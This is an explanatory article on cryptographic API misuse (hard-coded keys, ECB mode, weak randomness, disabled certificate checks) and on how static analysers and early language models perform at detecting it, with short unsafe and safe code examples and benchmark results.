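# Language models as detectors of cryptographic misuse in real software

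## What cryptographic misuse is and why it matters

Cryptographic misuse means calling a cryptographic function in a way that loses the protection it should give. Few programmers write encryption from scratch. To encrypt a file or sign a login token, a programmer calls a ready-made library through its API, the set of functions it offers to other programs, and chooses settings such as the cipher, the key, the source of random numbers, and whether to check the server's identity. A bad setting seldom causes an error message. The program compiles and runs, and the stored data look scrambled, but an attacker who knows the flaw can read them. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, call the main harm a false sense of security, because developers trust the underlying mathematics although their own code has removed its protection.

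Cryptographic misuse follows patterns, so software can search for it. For more than a decade, static analysers did most of this searching. These tools, such as CryptoGuard, inspect code without running it, usually by applying fixed rules. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code and can describe a flaw in words, are now an alternative.

In a case of cryptographic misuse, the fault and its repair lie in the application, often in a single line. Cryptography can also fail because of a fault in the library or a weakness in the algorithm. *CWE-338*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists a library for secure web connections whose random generator could produce only 65,536 different keys. A programmer who used that library correctly still got a key that an attacker could find by trying them all. A weak algorithm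 is insecure even when it is implemented perfectly. For example, MD5 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and since 2004 attackers have had practical ways to make two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

Misuse is harder to separate from a weakness in the algorithm itself once that weakness is public. MD5 is a broken algorithm, but using it today where security depends on it is the programmer's mistake, and catalogues of misuse count it as one. Andersson and Monperrus give the example of Beego, a web application framework that used MD5 to make its cache keys. An attacker who could produce a collision might overwrite a legitimate cache entry and make the site serve a malicious page.

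### Four flaws in code

A hard-coded key is a key written into the source code. In Python, with the common cipher AES in a sound mode of operation called GCM, it looks like this:

```python
key = b"k3y-for-backups!"             # unsafe: the same in every copy
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

```python
key = keystore.load("backups")        # safe: random, and kept out of the code
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
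```

When a program contains a hard-coded key, anyone who obtains the program can extract the key and decrypt whatever any copy has encrypted with it. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) recorded the network traffic of a mobile game with between 50 and 100 million installations and decrypted it with the key that their analyser, CryptoLint, had extracted from the app. A bookmark manager in the same sample encrypted its users' Google passwords with a constant key, so they were also trivial to recover. If the key is used to sign data, an attacker can forge signatures. Kiali, a management console, shipped with a default signing key that let outsiders create valid administrator tokens. MITRE's entry for this flaw, *CWE-321*, lists examples in industrial control equipment and in a Wi-Fi router service whose built-in key gave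 attackers full control.

The second flaw is electronic codebook (ECB) mode. AES works on 16-byte blocks, so a longer message needs a rule, called a mode, for handling one block after another. ECB is the simplest mode and encrypts each block separately under the same key.

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)                     # unsafe
ciphertext = cipher.encrypt(message)
```

```python
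cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)                     # safe: new random nonce
ciphertext, tag = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(message)
```

Under ECB, equal blocks of plaintext (the readable message) become equal blocks of ciphertext. Take a key of sixteen zero bytes and a message of two blocks, each also all zeros. In hexadecimal:

```
plaintext   00000000000000000000000000000000  00000000000000000000000000000000
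ciphertext  66e94bd4ef8a2c3b884cfa59ca342b2e  66e94bd4ef8a2c3b884cfa59ca342b2e
```

An attacker without the key cannot read either block but can see that they match, which in a table of encrypted salaries or passwords can reveal that two people have the same one. Cryptographers make this objection precise with a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure only if no attacker does better than chance. To win against ECB, the attacker submits one message with two identical blocks and another with two different blocks. The ciphertext blocks match only if the first message was encrypted, so the attacker always guesses correctly. Egele and colleagues cite a general theorem that no encryption scheme can pass this test unless it uses randomness or keeps some changing state, such as a counter, and ECB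 does neither.

Many programmers used ECB without choosing it, because requesting only "AES" in Java or on Android gave them AES in ECB mode. Egele and colleagues found ECB in 7,656 apps, 5,656 of which used it through this default.

The safe version uses GCM, which takes a nonce, a number that the program must use only once with a given key. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) explain in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* that if a nonce is repeated, an attacker can recover the key that authenticates messages, forge new messages, and learn the bitwise difference between the two plaintexts encrypted with it. The Python call above generates a new nonce each time, but a programmer can override it with a constant.

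A predictable random generator does its damage when a program uses it for keys or tokens:

```python
random.seed(int(time.time() * 1000))     # unsafe: the clock, in milliseconds
token = random.getrandbits(128)          # goes into a password-reset link
```

```python
token = secrets.randbits(128)            # safe: the system's secure generator
```

An ordinary generator calculates all of its output from the seed, which here is the time, so an attacker can guess the seed instead of trying all 2^128 possible values of the 128-bit token. An attacker who requests a reset for somebody else's account knows when the server made the token to within a second or so, which leaves about 1,000 seeds to try. A better seed only partly solves the problem, because an attacker who sees enough output from an ordinary generator can work out what comes next. A security plugin for the web server Caddy took one-time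 login values from Go's ordinary generator, and attackers could predict them and replay forged requests.

The last of the four is disabled certificate validation, which can take one argument:

```python
requests.post("https://bank.example/login", data=form, verify=False)  # unsafe
```

```python
requests.post("https://bank.example/login", data=form)  # safe: checks by default
```

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given server. A program that doesn't check the certificate still encrypts its traffic, but it will send that traffic to any server that answers. If a banking app skips the check, someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can answer with their own certificate, read the user's password, and pass the request on to the bank without the user or the bank noticing. Andersson and Monperrus count national firewalls among the possible attackers. They also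 mention Traefik, a widely used program for routing web traffic. Its setting for turning verification on actually turned it off, so an administrator who carefully followed the manual would have been unprotected.

### Salts, initialization vectors and iteration counts

Cipher block chaining (CBC) can also leak matches, as ECB does. In CBC, the program mixes each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the programmer supplies a starting value, called the initialization vector. A random value makes the same message encrypt differently every time, but if the value is constant, equal messages give equal ciphertexts, and an attacker can spot repeats or build a dictionary of known ones.

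When a program makes a key from a password, it also has to choose an iteration count and a salt. People choose guessable passwords, so a function such as PBKDF2 slows down every guess by repeating a hash computation that many times. The salt is a random value that the function mixes in and the program stores next to the result.

```python
key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, b"salt", 1_000)    # unsafe
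```

```python
salt = secrets.token_bytes(16)                                   # safe: stored
key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 600_000)
```

If each guess takes c rounds of hashing, an attacker with a list of N likely passwords must compute cN rounds to try them all. If every user has the same salt, the attacker only has to do this once for all users, and can do it before stealing anything. If every user has a different random salt, the attacker must compute another cN rounds for each user. Suppose the list holds ten million passwords and the attacker's hardware computes a billion rounds a second. Trying the whole list against one salt takes ten seconds at 1,000 rounds per guess and an hour and forty minutes at 600,000.

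The standard for password-based encryption once recommended at least 1,000 rounds, and Egele and colleagues used that as their threshold in 2013. By May 2023, OWASP, an application security non-profit, was recommending 600,000 rounds for PBKDF2 with the hash SHA-256, according to the documentation of the security product AQtive Guard. In *CRYPTBARA*, which describes a detector for Python code, Cho, Yu and Woo require 100,000. A program with 50,000 rounds is therefore correct under one published rule and a high-severity misuse under another, so anyone comparing detectors has to check which rule the labels follow.

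Developers who try to improve their encryption can still misuse it. Egele and colleagues traced one open-source password manager through two years of revisions, each of which improved the encryption but still broke a rule. At first it put two random bytes before each password and encrypted the result in ECB mode, which hid repeats only within the password's first 14 bytes. The developer then moved to CBC but hardcoded the initialization vector, so two equal passwords still had a 1 in 65,536 chance of encrypting identically. Later versions drew the vector at random, but from the ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

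### Why context decides

Both of these lines use the same generator:

```python
roll = random.randrange(1, 7)        # a die in a board game
code = random.randrange(1_000_000)   # a login code sent by text message
```

Someone who can predict the output of a random number generator can win a board game if it rolls the dice, or get into an account if it generates the login code. MITRE acknowledges that a mediocre source of randomness is sometimes sufficient, or even preferable because it is faster, so a detector that reports every call to such a generator will be wrong much of the time.

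The number of misuses an analyser reports can depend heavily on how it looks for them. Andersson and Monperrus ran four analysers over 328 open-source Go projects. Gosec, which looks for calls to blacklisted functions, reported insecure randomness 2,517 times. CodeQL, which follows a random number through the program and reports it if it reaches a cryptographic function, made 14 reports. Neither figure is the true count. Gosec's must include many random numbers that have no security purpose, while CodeQL's approach may miss a login code that goes straight into a text message without reaching a cryptographic function.

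The other flaws also depend on context. A constant key is a serious flaw in symmetric encryption, where the same secret key encrypts and decrypts, but a public key isn't secret, so a programmer can safely write it into an app. The login protocol Kerberos uses a fixed initialization vector safely because it fills the first block of each message with random data and discards that block after decryption. Elsayed and colleagues describe a false alarm caused by reading one line at a time. A program creates an array of twelve zeros to hold a nonce, which looks like a hard-coded value, but the next line overwrites the zeros with secure random bytes.

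Cho and colleagues give an opposite example, in which a function reasonably derives a key from what the user types but returns a fixed default key if the user types nothing. An analyser can follow the data through such a function and still fail to detect that a user who just presses Enter gets no protection. A detector therefore needs context from the neighbouring lines, as well as context that may not be in any file, such as whether players bet money on the die.

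### How common misuse is

The best-known count of cryptographic misuse comes from Egele and colleagues, who downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store between May and July 2012 and found that 15,134 used cryptographic functions. Their tool, CryptoLint, finished analyzing 11,748 of these, and 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules for using cryptography.

| Flaw | Apps | Share of the 11,748 |
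|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Constant symmetric key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Constant initialization vector in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Fewer than 1,000 rounds for a password-based key | 1,636 | 14% |
| Constant seed for the secure random generator | 1,629 | 14% |
| Constant salt | 1,574 | 13% |

A tool reported these misuses. Egele and colleagues confirmed some by hand, including those in the game and the bookmark manager, but nobody checked ten thousand apps for real damage. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) wrote that such studies found misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps that use cryptographic functions, but objected that the studies had not examined in any depth whether the findings were valid or how severe they were. The objection is sound, as a study from Columbia University illustrates. According to Help Net Security's *Popular Android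 apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*, the researchers tested 1,780 popular apps against 26 rules and found that every app broke at least one. They found an unsafe random generator in 1,775 apps, but it is unlikely that most of those generators protected anything. The 820 apps with a hard-coded symmetric key are more worrying.

The 2026 count by Andersson and Monperrus covers 328 projects in Go, a language used for much internet infrastructure. Their four analysers made 7,473 reports, counting a line twice if two tools flagged it. The tools seldom agreed, and all four flagged the same line in only 1.3% of cases. CodeQL found something in 28.4% of the projects and Snyk Code in 92.7%, so the share of Go projects that misuse cryptography remains very uncertain. The newer evidence does establish that the old errors persist. *From base cases to backdoors* (Olaiya and Nadkarni, 2025)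 examined calls from 20,508 Android apps and still found ECB. In a few cases, the code chose ECB for older versions of Android and a secure mode for newer ones, although the secure mode had long been available on both.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on test data from over 2.8 million applications, gives a much lower figure. It ranks cryptographic failures fourth and reports that, on average, 3.80% of applications had at least one of the category's 32 weaknesses. Both figures cover largely the same flaws. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A04:2025* includes hard-coded keys, predictable initialization vectors and salts, password hashing that takes too little computation, and unchecked certificate chains. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of denominator. Egele and colleagues calculated their 88% only from apps that call cryptographic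 functions and that CryptoLint could analyse. The same 10,327 apps are about 7% of everything they downloaded.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers need a benchmark to judge a detector, because the number of reports alone does not show how good it is. A benchmark is code in which someone has already labelled the known misuses. Suppose a project contains 20 known misuses and a detector makes 25 reports, of which 15 are correct. The other 10 are false alarms, which either report a flaw that is not there or give the wrong cause.

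Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of known misuses that the detector finds, 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't earn a good score by reporting every call. If the project makes 200 cryptographic calls and a detector reports all of them, its recall is 100% and its precision 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but the F1 score is 18%. F1 treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, but users may not. A developer who has to read every report may prefer high precision, while an auditor of banking software may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

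All of these scores depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the code. If the labellers mark the board-game die as a misuse, a detector that rightly ignores it loses recall, and one that flags every ordinary random number gains precision.

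## How static analysers look for misuse, and where they fail

Programs often set a key in one file and use it in another, so a static analyser has to connect the two places to check a rule such as "do not use a constant key". *CryptoGuard* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool of the same name that does this for Java programs and checks 16 rules. Researchers have since compared many newer detectors with it, including language models.

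### Following one key backward

This program, shortened from an example by Rahaman and colleagues, encrypts passwords:

```java
class PasswordEncryptor {
  Crypto crypto = new Crypto(getKey("pass.key"));

  byte[] encPass(String[] arg) {
    return crypto.encrypt(arg[0], arg[1]);     // text, key
  }
  static String getKey(String name) {
    String key = Context.getProperty(name);    // looks up a setting
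    if (key == null) key = "defaultkey";
    return key;
  }
}
class Crypto {
  String fallback;
  Crypto(String k) { fallback = k; }

  byte[] encrypt(String text, String key) {
    if (key == null) key = fallback;
    byte[] keyBytes = key.getBytes("UTF-8");
    SecretKeySpec spec = new SecretKeySpec(keyBytes, "AES");
    // ... encrypts the text with spec
  }
}
```

CryptoGuard first finds the API call that creates a key, here `SecretKeySpec`, whose first argument holds the key's bytes. It then works backward from that argument to collect every statement that could have affected its value, a method called backward slicing. The bytes come from `key`, which the caller may have supplied. The caller, `encPass`, passes item 1 of an array. If the caller supplied nothing, `key` takes the value of `fallback`, which the constructor received from `getKey`. `getKey` reads that value from a settings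 file or, if the file has no such setting, uses the text "defaultkey".

The slice now contains four constants: "UTF-8", 1, "pass.key" and "defaultkey". The rule forbids keys made from constants, so a tool that stopped here would raise four alarms, three of them false. "UTF-8" is a text encoding, 1 is a position in an array, and "pass.key" is the name of a setting. CryptoGuard discards such constants using general knowledge of how people write Java. For example, it ignores array positions and sizes, and names used to look things up. This leaves "defaultkey", a real hard-coded key used by every installation whose administrator forgot the setting.

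Eight of the 16 rules search for constants or other predictable values in this way. For those eight, the discarding step removed 76% of the alerts in 46 Apache projects and 80% in 6,181 Android apps. Rahaman and colleagues manually checked the 1,295 Apache alerts that remained across all 16 rules and judged 1,277 correct, a precision of 98.6%.

A value often passes through helper functions that call other helpers, and according to *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020), exploring these usually takes the most computation of any part of the analysis. CryptoGuard compromises by going only one level deep and relying on its discarding rules for anything deeper. If a programmer writes a key as `parseHexBinary("6A5B7C8A")`, the call resembles a lookup, so CryptoGuard discards the constant and misses the key. It missed 11 misuses in its developers'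 own test set for this reason.

### Describing correct use instead

CryptoGuard's rules mostly describe mistakes. CogniCrypt, another analyser for Java, has descriptions of correct use and reports whatever departs from them. Krüger, Späth and colleagues (2017), in *CrySL*, designed the language in which cryptographers write these descriptions, one for each Java class. They wanted experts to do this because most existing code misuses cryptography, so a tool that learned normal usage from existing code would learn the mistakes too. Their rule for the class that generates keys looks roughly like this:

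```
SPEC         KeyGenerator
ORDER        getInstance, init?, generateKey
CONSTRAINTS  algorithm in {"AES", "Blowfish"}
             algorithm in {"AES"} => keySize in {128, 192, 256}
ENSURES      generatedKey[key, algorithm]
```

The program must call `getInstance`, may call `init`, and must then call `generateKey`. If it makes these calls with permitted values, CogniCrypt marks the resulting key as `generatedKey`. The rule for the encryption class accepts only keys with that mark. The "defaultkey" in the earlier program lacks the mark because it did not come from an approved source, so CogniCrypt can report it without checking whether it is a constant.

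Rules that list safe practices and flag everything else can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, but they also raise false alarms about any safe practice missing from the list. One CogniCrypt rule accepts the bytes of a key only if they come from an existing key object, so it flags programs that read a key from a protected file or fill an array with secure random bytes. *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributed 549 false alarms in a collection of 3,489 open-source Android apps to this restriction.

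### Small changes that hide a misuse

Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, tested whether analysers still recognise a known misuse when it is written slightly differently. They collected 105 kinds of misuse from 20 years of papers and industry documents, chose 19 that the literature discusses often, and built a framework, MASC, that rewrites them in 12 ways. MASC inserted 20,303 altered misuses, all of which compiled, into 13 Android apps and four parts of a large Java project. The researchers then ran nine detectors on the resulting code.

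The detectors missed 7,540 of the altered misuses on average. Ami and colleagues examined 350 of the missed ones and traced them to 19 flaws in the tools, counting a flaw only if the tool's documentation promised to detect that misuse. Several involve DES, an old cipher with keys so short that an attacker can try them all. These lines all select it:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("DES");                      // the textbook form
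Cipher.getInstance("des");                      // CryptoGuard missed this
String a = "DES";  Cipher.getInstance(a);       // two popular tools missed this
Cipher.getInstance("DE$S".replace("$", ""));    // most of the nine missed this
```

Analysers also missed some misuses regardless of how the programmer had written them. CryptoGuard skipped every class whose package name ended in "android", so it could not properly analyse the apps of LinkedIn and the password manager LastPass. It also read only part of any large Android app, and found 871 of the 2,515 misuses in Ami and colleagues' Android sample before they fixed this. GitHub's code scanner and a related service, LGTM, did not flag requests for plain "AES", although Java then defaults to ECB mode. LGTM had scanned Apache Ignite, a widely used database project that contained this mistake, and would not have reported it.

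Olaiya and Nadkarni read 5,704 calls from Android apps by hand to check an objection from designers of these tools, that nobody writes `"DE$S".replace("$", "")` in a real program. They found apps that requested the weak cipher RC2 by its numeric identifier, 1.2.840.113549.3.2, which few reviewers would recognise. Other apps fetched the cipher's name from separately compiled native code, where an analyser that reads only Java can't find it. At least ten calls did this, and all ten were misuses.

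Such tricks are rare, so the most contrived MASC variants may be a poor guide to everyday performance. About half of the 118,749 cipher calls in Olaiya and Nadkarni's collection simply named the cipher in a plain string. But the tools also fail on ordinary variation in how people write code. When Olaiya and Nadkarni tested popular detectors on 23 basic ways of writing a call that they had seen in the apps, 12 of these forms, accounting for about 12,800 calls, defeated every tool.

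### Where false alarms come from

Chen and colleagues ran CryptoGuard on their Android apps and got 972 alarms about constant keys and passwords. One bug caused 599 of them (62%). CryptoGuard assumed that a program assigns each variable only once, but the intermediate code it analyses can assign a variable several times. In one example, a variable first held "jks", the name of a file format for storing keys, and later held the user's password. When CryptoGuard traced where the password came from, it missed the later assignment, went back to the earlier one, and reported "jks" as a hard-coded password. The same bug caused 1,438 of 1,510 alarms about low iteration counts.

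These figures differ from a precision of 98.6% partly because the two groups checked different things. Rahaman and colleagues had reviewed all their Apache alerts, but they did not review the Android alerts in the same way. Chen and colleagues also tested a newer release, in which a change to the underlying software had exposed the bug far more often. Bugs also made CryptoGuard miss misuse. One check for apps that accept any server's certificate never ran, because another rule overwrote it. CryptoGuard also reported short RSA keys only if their length was an even number, so it would not flag a key of 1,023 bits.

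Overly strict rules caused many other false alarms. CryptoGuard required at least 512 bits for elliptic-curve public keys, which are much shorter than RSA keys of equal strength. It therefore rejected 256-bit keys that current standards accept, which caused 16 of its 30 alarms about weak public keys. CogniCrypt required a fresh random initialization vector even for decryption, which must use the same vector as encryption. Chen and colleagues saw at least 280 alarms of this kind.

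Rules that ignore context caused another large group of false alarms. CryptoGuard raised 9,042 alarms about Java's ordinary random number generator, and Chen and colleagues found that 2,602 of them were in places where predictable numbers do no harm, such as an animation or a music player that picks the next track. CryptoGuard also flagged ECB mode inside Google's cryptographic library Tink, where the programmers had used it as a building block for a secure mode. Of 1,645 alarms about unencrypted web addresses, 477 concerned connections from a device to itself.

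Sometimes a protocol requires the developer to write code that an analyser flags. The international standard for electronic passports prescribes a fixed initialization vector in one of its protocols, and a program that used a random one could not read the passport. NTLM, an old Microsoft login protocol, requires weak algorithms, and the code that supports it in one popular library triggered 233 of 716 alarms about ECB and weak ciphers. Chen and colleagues count these as false alarms because the developer made no mistake and can't change the protocol alone. That is fair to the developer, but a company auditing its own network would still want to know that a program accepts NTLM.

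This work can't be used to estimate an overall false-alarm rate, because Chen and colleagues deliberately sampled alarms that were very common or looked wrong. They put little weight on the total percentage themselves. The 62% figure is more reliable because they fixed the bug, reran CryptoGuard on every app, and counted the alarms that disappeared, but it applies only to one rule category in one release, on Android apps.

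### Scores on benchmarks, and answers from developers

*Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* (Zhang, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) compared six tools on three benchmarks. CryptoBench and the OWASP Benchmark consist of small programs written for testing, while MUBench takes its code from real projects. The table gives each tool's F1 score in percent.

| Tool | CryptoBench | MUBench | OWASP Benchmark |
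|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoGuard | 85 | 66 | 93 |
| CogniCrypt | 72 | 71 | 61 |
| Xanitizer | 70 | 72 | 100 |
| SonarQube | 46 | 54 | 41 |
| FindSecBugs | 43 | 55 | 96 |
| CryptoTutor | 24 | not tested | not tested |

The ranking of analysers changes with the benchmark. FindSecBugs, a free plugin, scores 96 on the OWASP programs, which exercise only three Java classes, and 43 on CryptoBench, where most programs pass values between functions. No tool scores above 72 on the real code of MUBench. CryptoGuard made no false reports there but found only 49% of the labelled misuses. Its precision has ranged from 100% on MUBench to less than 40% for one kind of alarm on Android, so a single precision figure for an analyser means little unless the reader knows what code it was measured on.

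Zhang and colleagues then tested whether developers wanted the reports. They ran five of the tools on 200 Apache projects, sampled the output, removed the false alarms by hand, and sent 57 pull requests (proposed code changes). Each gave the location of the misuse, its security implications, and the tool's advice for fixing it. Developers rejected 30 and did not answer 10. They agreed with the other 17 but accepted only 9, or 16% of the 57.

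Of the 30 rejected reports, 16 concerned code that the developers considered irrelevant to security. One project used MD5 to compare columns in a database, and another used ordinary random numbers to choose which server to contact next. Ten more reports concerned test code or outdated code. For the remaining four, the developers wanted to see a working attack first. Developers welcomed five of the seven reports about ciphers but none of the seven about random number generators.

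Developers left some problems unfixed that they did want to fix, because the advice they got was poor. One tool recommended replacing ECB with CBC, which is a one-word change. But CBC also needs an initialization vector, so a developer who followed the advice literally would get a program that crashed. Other developers agreed that their certificate checks were unsafe but found the repair too complicated, because it involved obtaining and configuring certificate files as well as changing the code.

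A rejection does not prove that the code was safe, since maintainers are busy and may underestimate an attack. Zhang and colleagues also chose only a few reports for each Java class, so the 16% does not describe a typical batch of alerts. Raw output would probably have fared worse, because it would have included the false alarms. Apache developers gave Rahaman and colleagues similarly mixed answers. Ranger's developers fixed constant default passwords, but Hadoop's explained that they used MD5 only to detect accidental damage to files, and Tomcat's kept MD5 in one login method because the major browsers supported nothing better.

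### Four tools, four different answers

In the Go comparison by Andersson and Monperrus, the gap between Gosec and CodeQL on weak random numbers was part of a wider disagreement:

| Tool | Alerts about weak randomness | All alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0 | 1,266 |
| CodeQL | 14 | 256 |
| Snyk Code | 17 | 1,755 |
| Gosec | 2,517 | 4,196 |

Gopher's zero is odd, because its developers list weak randomness among the misuses it detects. The 7,473 alerts fall on 6,152 distinct lines, and all four tools flagged only 1.3% of those lines. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the tools cover between 4 and 13 of the study's 14 kinds of misuse and can't agree on a flaw that only one of them looks for. Gopher also failed on 75 projects and CodeQL on 27. All four tools cover unsafe settings in TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, but they agreed on only 80 of 1,391 lines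 there, or about 6%. They agreed on no lines for any other kind of misuse.

These are all alerts, and nobody had labelled the code beforehand, so the study can't give any tool's precision or recall. Andersson and Monperrus inspected small samples by hand. Of five TLS alerts that only Gosec raised, three were false and the other two concerned options that were unsafe only if somebody turned them on. They noticed that alerts were more often right when tools agreed, and they suggest combining several tools. All five TLS alerts they sampled from those shared by the four tools were correct. But agreement did not guarantee relevance. Of five short keys that three tools agreed on, four were in mock or example code that was unlikely to reach users.

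The study did not test a language model. Snyk Code contains what its maker calls an "AI engine", but the company has not published how it works, so the result is not evidence about language models in general.

### What the analysers do well

A static analyser with fixed rules gives the same reports every time it runs on the same code, unless it runs out of time. (Rahaman and colleagues stopped each Android analysis after ten minutes and got only partial results for 9% of the apps.) A team can so run it after every change to a program to see whether a flaw has gone or a new one has appeared. Its errors are also repeatable, so developers can fix them. CryptoGuard's developers adopted all three corrections that Ami and colleagues sent them, including one for the lower-case "des".

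The tools are also usually fast. CryptoGuard took an average of 3.3 minutes per Apache project, and those projects averaged 402,000 lines of code, with 2.6 million in the largest. It is this fast because it starts from the cryptographic calls and skips most of the program. In the Go comparison, the median time per project was 16 seconds for Snyk Code and 219 seconds for CodeQL, which first has to build a database of the code. Xanitizer, however, took almost six days to get its perfect score on the OWASP Benchmark, although it was also searching for other kinds of flaw.

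Static analysers' greatest technical strength is following a value through many functions. Rahaman and colleagues wrote 13 test cases in which a misused value passed through more than two functions. CryptoGuard found all 13, while the commercial analyser Coverity found three. CryptoGuard's developers designed that test, but Zhang and colleagues also concluded that tracing values between functions was a likely reason why CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and Xanitizer did better than SonarQube. CodeQL can follow functions as well as values. In the Go projects, it found remote-login code in which the programmers' own function for checking a server's identity accepted every server.

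Tracing shows where a value comes from and where it goes, but judging whether it is misused also requires knowing what it is for. When Rahaman and colleagues reported weak random numbers in Apache Spark, its developers confirmed the finding but said the code was not critical to security. Rahaman and colleagues doubted that static analysis could ever remove alerts of this kind, because doing so would require in-depth knowledge of the project and of what its developers considered worth protecting.

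## Language models on purpose-written test cases

A language model can use names and comments as well as function calls, so it might be able to tell what a key or a random number is for, which static analysers do badly. In 2024 three groups tested this on short programs written as test cases. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones they used, so their scores are out of date. Their methods still matter because the same prompts, scoring rules and faulty labels would also distort a test of a current model.

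### The test programs

Most of these studies use CryptoAPI-Bench, which CryptoGuard's developers built to compare their tool with others. *Evaluation of Static Vulnerability Detection Tools with Java Cryptographic API Benchmarks* (Afrose, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes its current version, which has 181 small Java programs covering 18 kinds of misuse. In 45 basic cases, all the relevant code is in one method. In the other 136, the value that matters comes from another method, class or field, or depends on a condition. Sixty-five programs test for a weak cipher or a weak hash, but only three test certificate validation.

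Of the 181 programs, 144 contain a misuse and 37 are safe. More than half of the safe ones follow the same pattern as this one, shortened here:

```java
void go(int choice) {                          // main calls go(2)
  Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("RC2");   // weak
  if (choice > 1)
    cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");
  cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
}
```

One test program creates a cipher with the weak algorithm RC2 but, in a conditional branch, replaces it with AES before encrypting anything. An analyser that ignores the condition will raise a false alarm about RC2. None of the four analysers that Afrose and colleagues tested could follow such conditions.

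The second set comes from MASC, the framework that exposed gaps in analysers by rewriting known misuses. Studies of language models use only 30 to 37 of its smallest programs. One contains this certificate check:

```java
void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] certs, String s)
    throws CertificateException {
  if (!(null != s || s.equalsIgnoreCase("RSA") || certs.length >= 314))
    throw new CertificateException("Error");
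}
```

The method accepts a certificate without checking it whenever `s` has a value, even though it appears able to reject one. In that case, the first test inside the brackets is true, and the exclamation mark turns the result to false.

The third set is the OWASP Benchmark, which OWASP describes as Java programs that a tester can run and attack. Version 1.2 has 2,740 programs, and 975 of them concern weak ciphers, weak hashes or weak random numbers. Of those, 477 are flawed and 498 are safe. They are longer on average than the programs in CryptoAPI-Bench.

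### What a better prompt changed

Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi (2024), in *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on an older version of CryptoAPI-Bench with 171 programs. They asked the model three times to assess each program's security and identify any vulnerabilities, and pooled the answers. Then they rewrote the prompts and repeated the test. They took CryptoGuard's scores from earlier literature instead of running the tool themselves. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

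| Misuse | CryptoGuard | ChatGPT, plain prompt | ChatGPT, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable key | 77 | 92 | 95 |
| Short RSA key | 80 | 91 | 97 |
| Weak randomness | 83 | 89 | 95 |
| Constant initialization vector | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| Constant salt | 86 | 89 | 92 |
| Weak hash | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| ECB mode | 92 | 92 | 97 |
| Constant key-store password | 94 | 93 | 97 |
| Constant encryption password | 88 | 82 | 86 |
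| Weak cipher | 92 | 80 | 98 |
| Unsafe secure-connection settings | 96 | 82 | 96 |
| Low iteration count | 77 | 59 | 85 |

With the plain prompt, ChatGPT was clearly ahead in five categories and clearly behind in four. The revised prompts raised its average from 86% to 94.6% and put it ahead in ten categories. It tied on secure connections and stayed slightly behind on encryption passwords.

The revised prompts included instructions to act as a security expert, keep answers short, and work out calculations and conditions before judging the code. They also broke each rule into smaller steps and gave worked examples. One program set the length of a salt to `keysize/64` with a key size of 256, which made the salt only 4 bytes long, which is too short. GPT-3.5 detected this problem with the revised prompt but not with the plain one.

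Much of the improvement came from the 20 programs like the RC2 example, for which GPT-3.5 gave 60 answers. False alarms among these fell from 54 with the plain prompt to 19 with the revised prompts. On the 13 basic safe programs, which produced 39 answers, false alarms fell only from 9 to 7. The revised prompts also helped GPT-3.5 follow values stored in an object's fields. In those cases, 56 of 57 answers found the misuse, up from 44 with the plain prompt.

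The prompts gave the model knowledge as well as a method. GPT-3.5 had accepted the ciphers IDEA and Blowfish, which the benchmark counts as weak. It had also recommended CBC for client-server communication, although CBC does not detect tampering and can expose the connection to attack. Firouzi and colleagues addressed such mistakes by listing bad practices in the prompt. This is a sensible way to use a model, but it again relies on a hand-written list of rules, which a language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

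The 94.6% probably overstates the method's performance, because Firouzi and colleagues wrote the revised prompts after studying GPT-3.5's mistakes on the same programs. They tried to rule this out by testing the prompts on 34 programs from another benchmark, CamBench, in areas where the model had been weak, and got an F1 score above 90%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small. They also wrote a separate prompt for each category of misuse, and seem to have given each program the prompt for its own category. If so, GPT-3.5 was given the kind of flaw to look for, which someone auditing an unfamiliar project would not know.

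### Scores that a constant answer would earn

Masood and Vargas Martin (2024), in *Beyond Static Tools*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on all three sets. They concluded that it beat the best static analysers on CryptoAPI-Bench and MASC but lagged on the OWASP programs. It lagged there because it called almost everything flawed.

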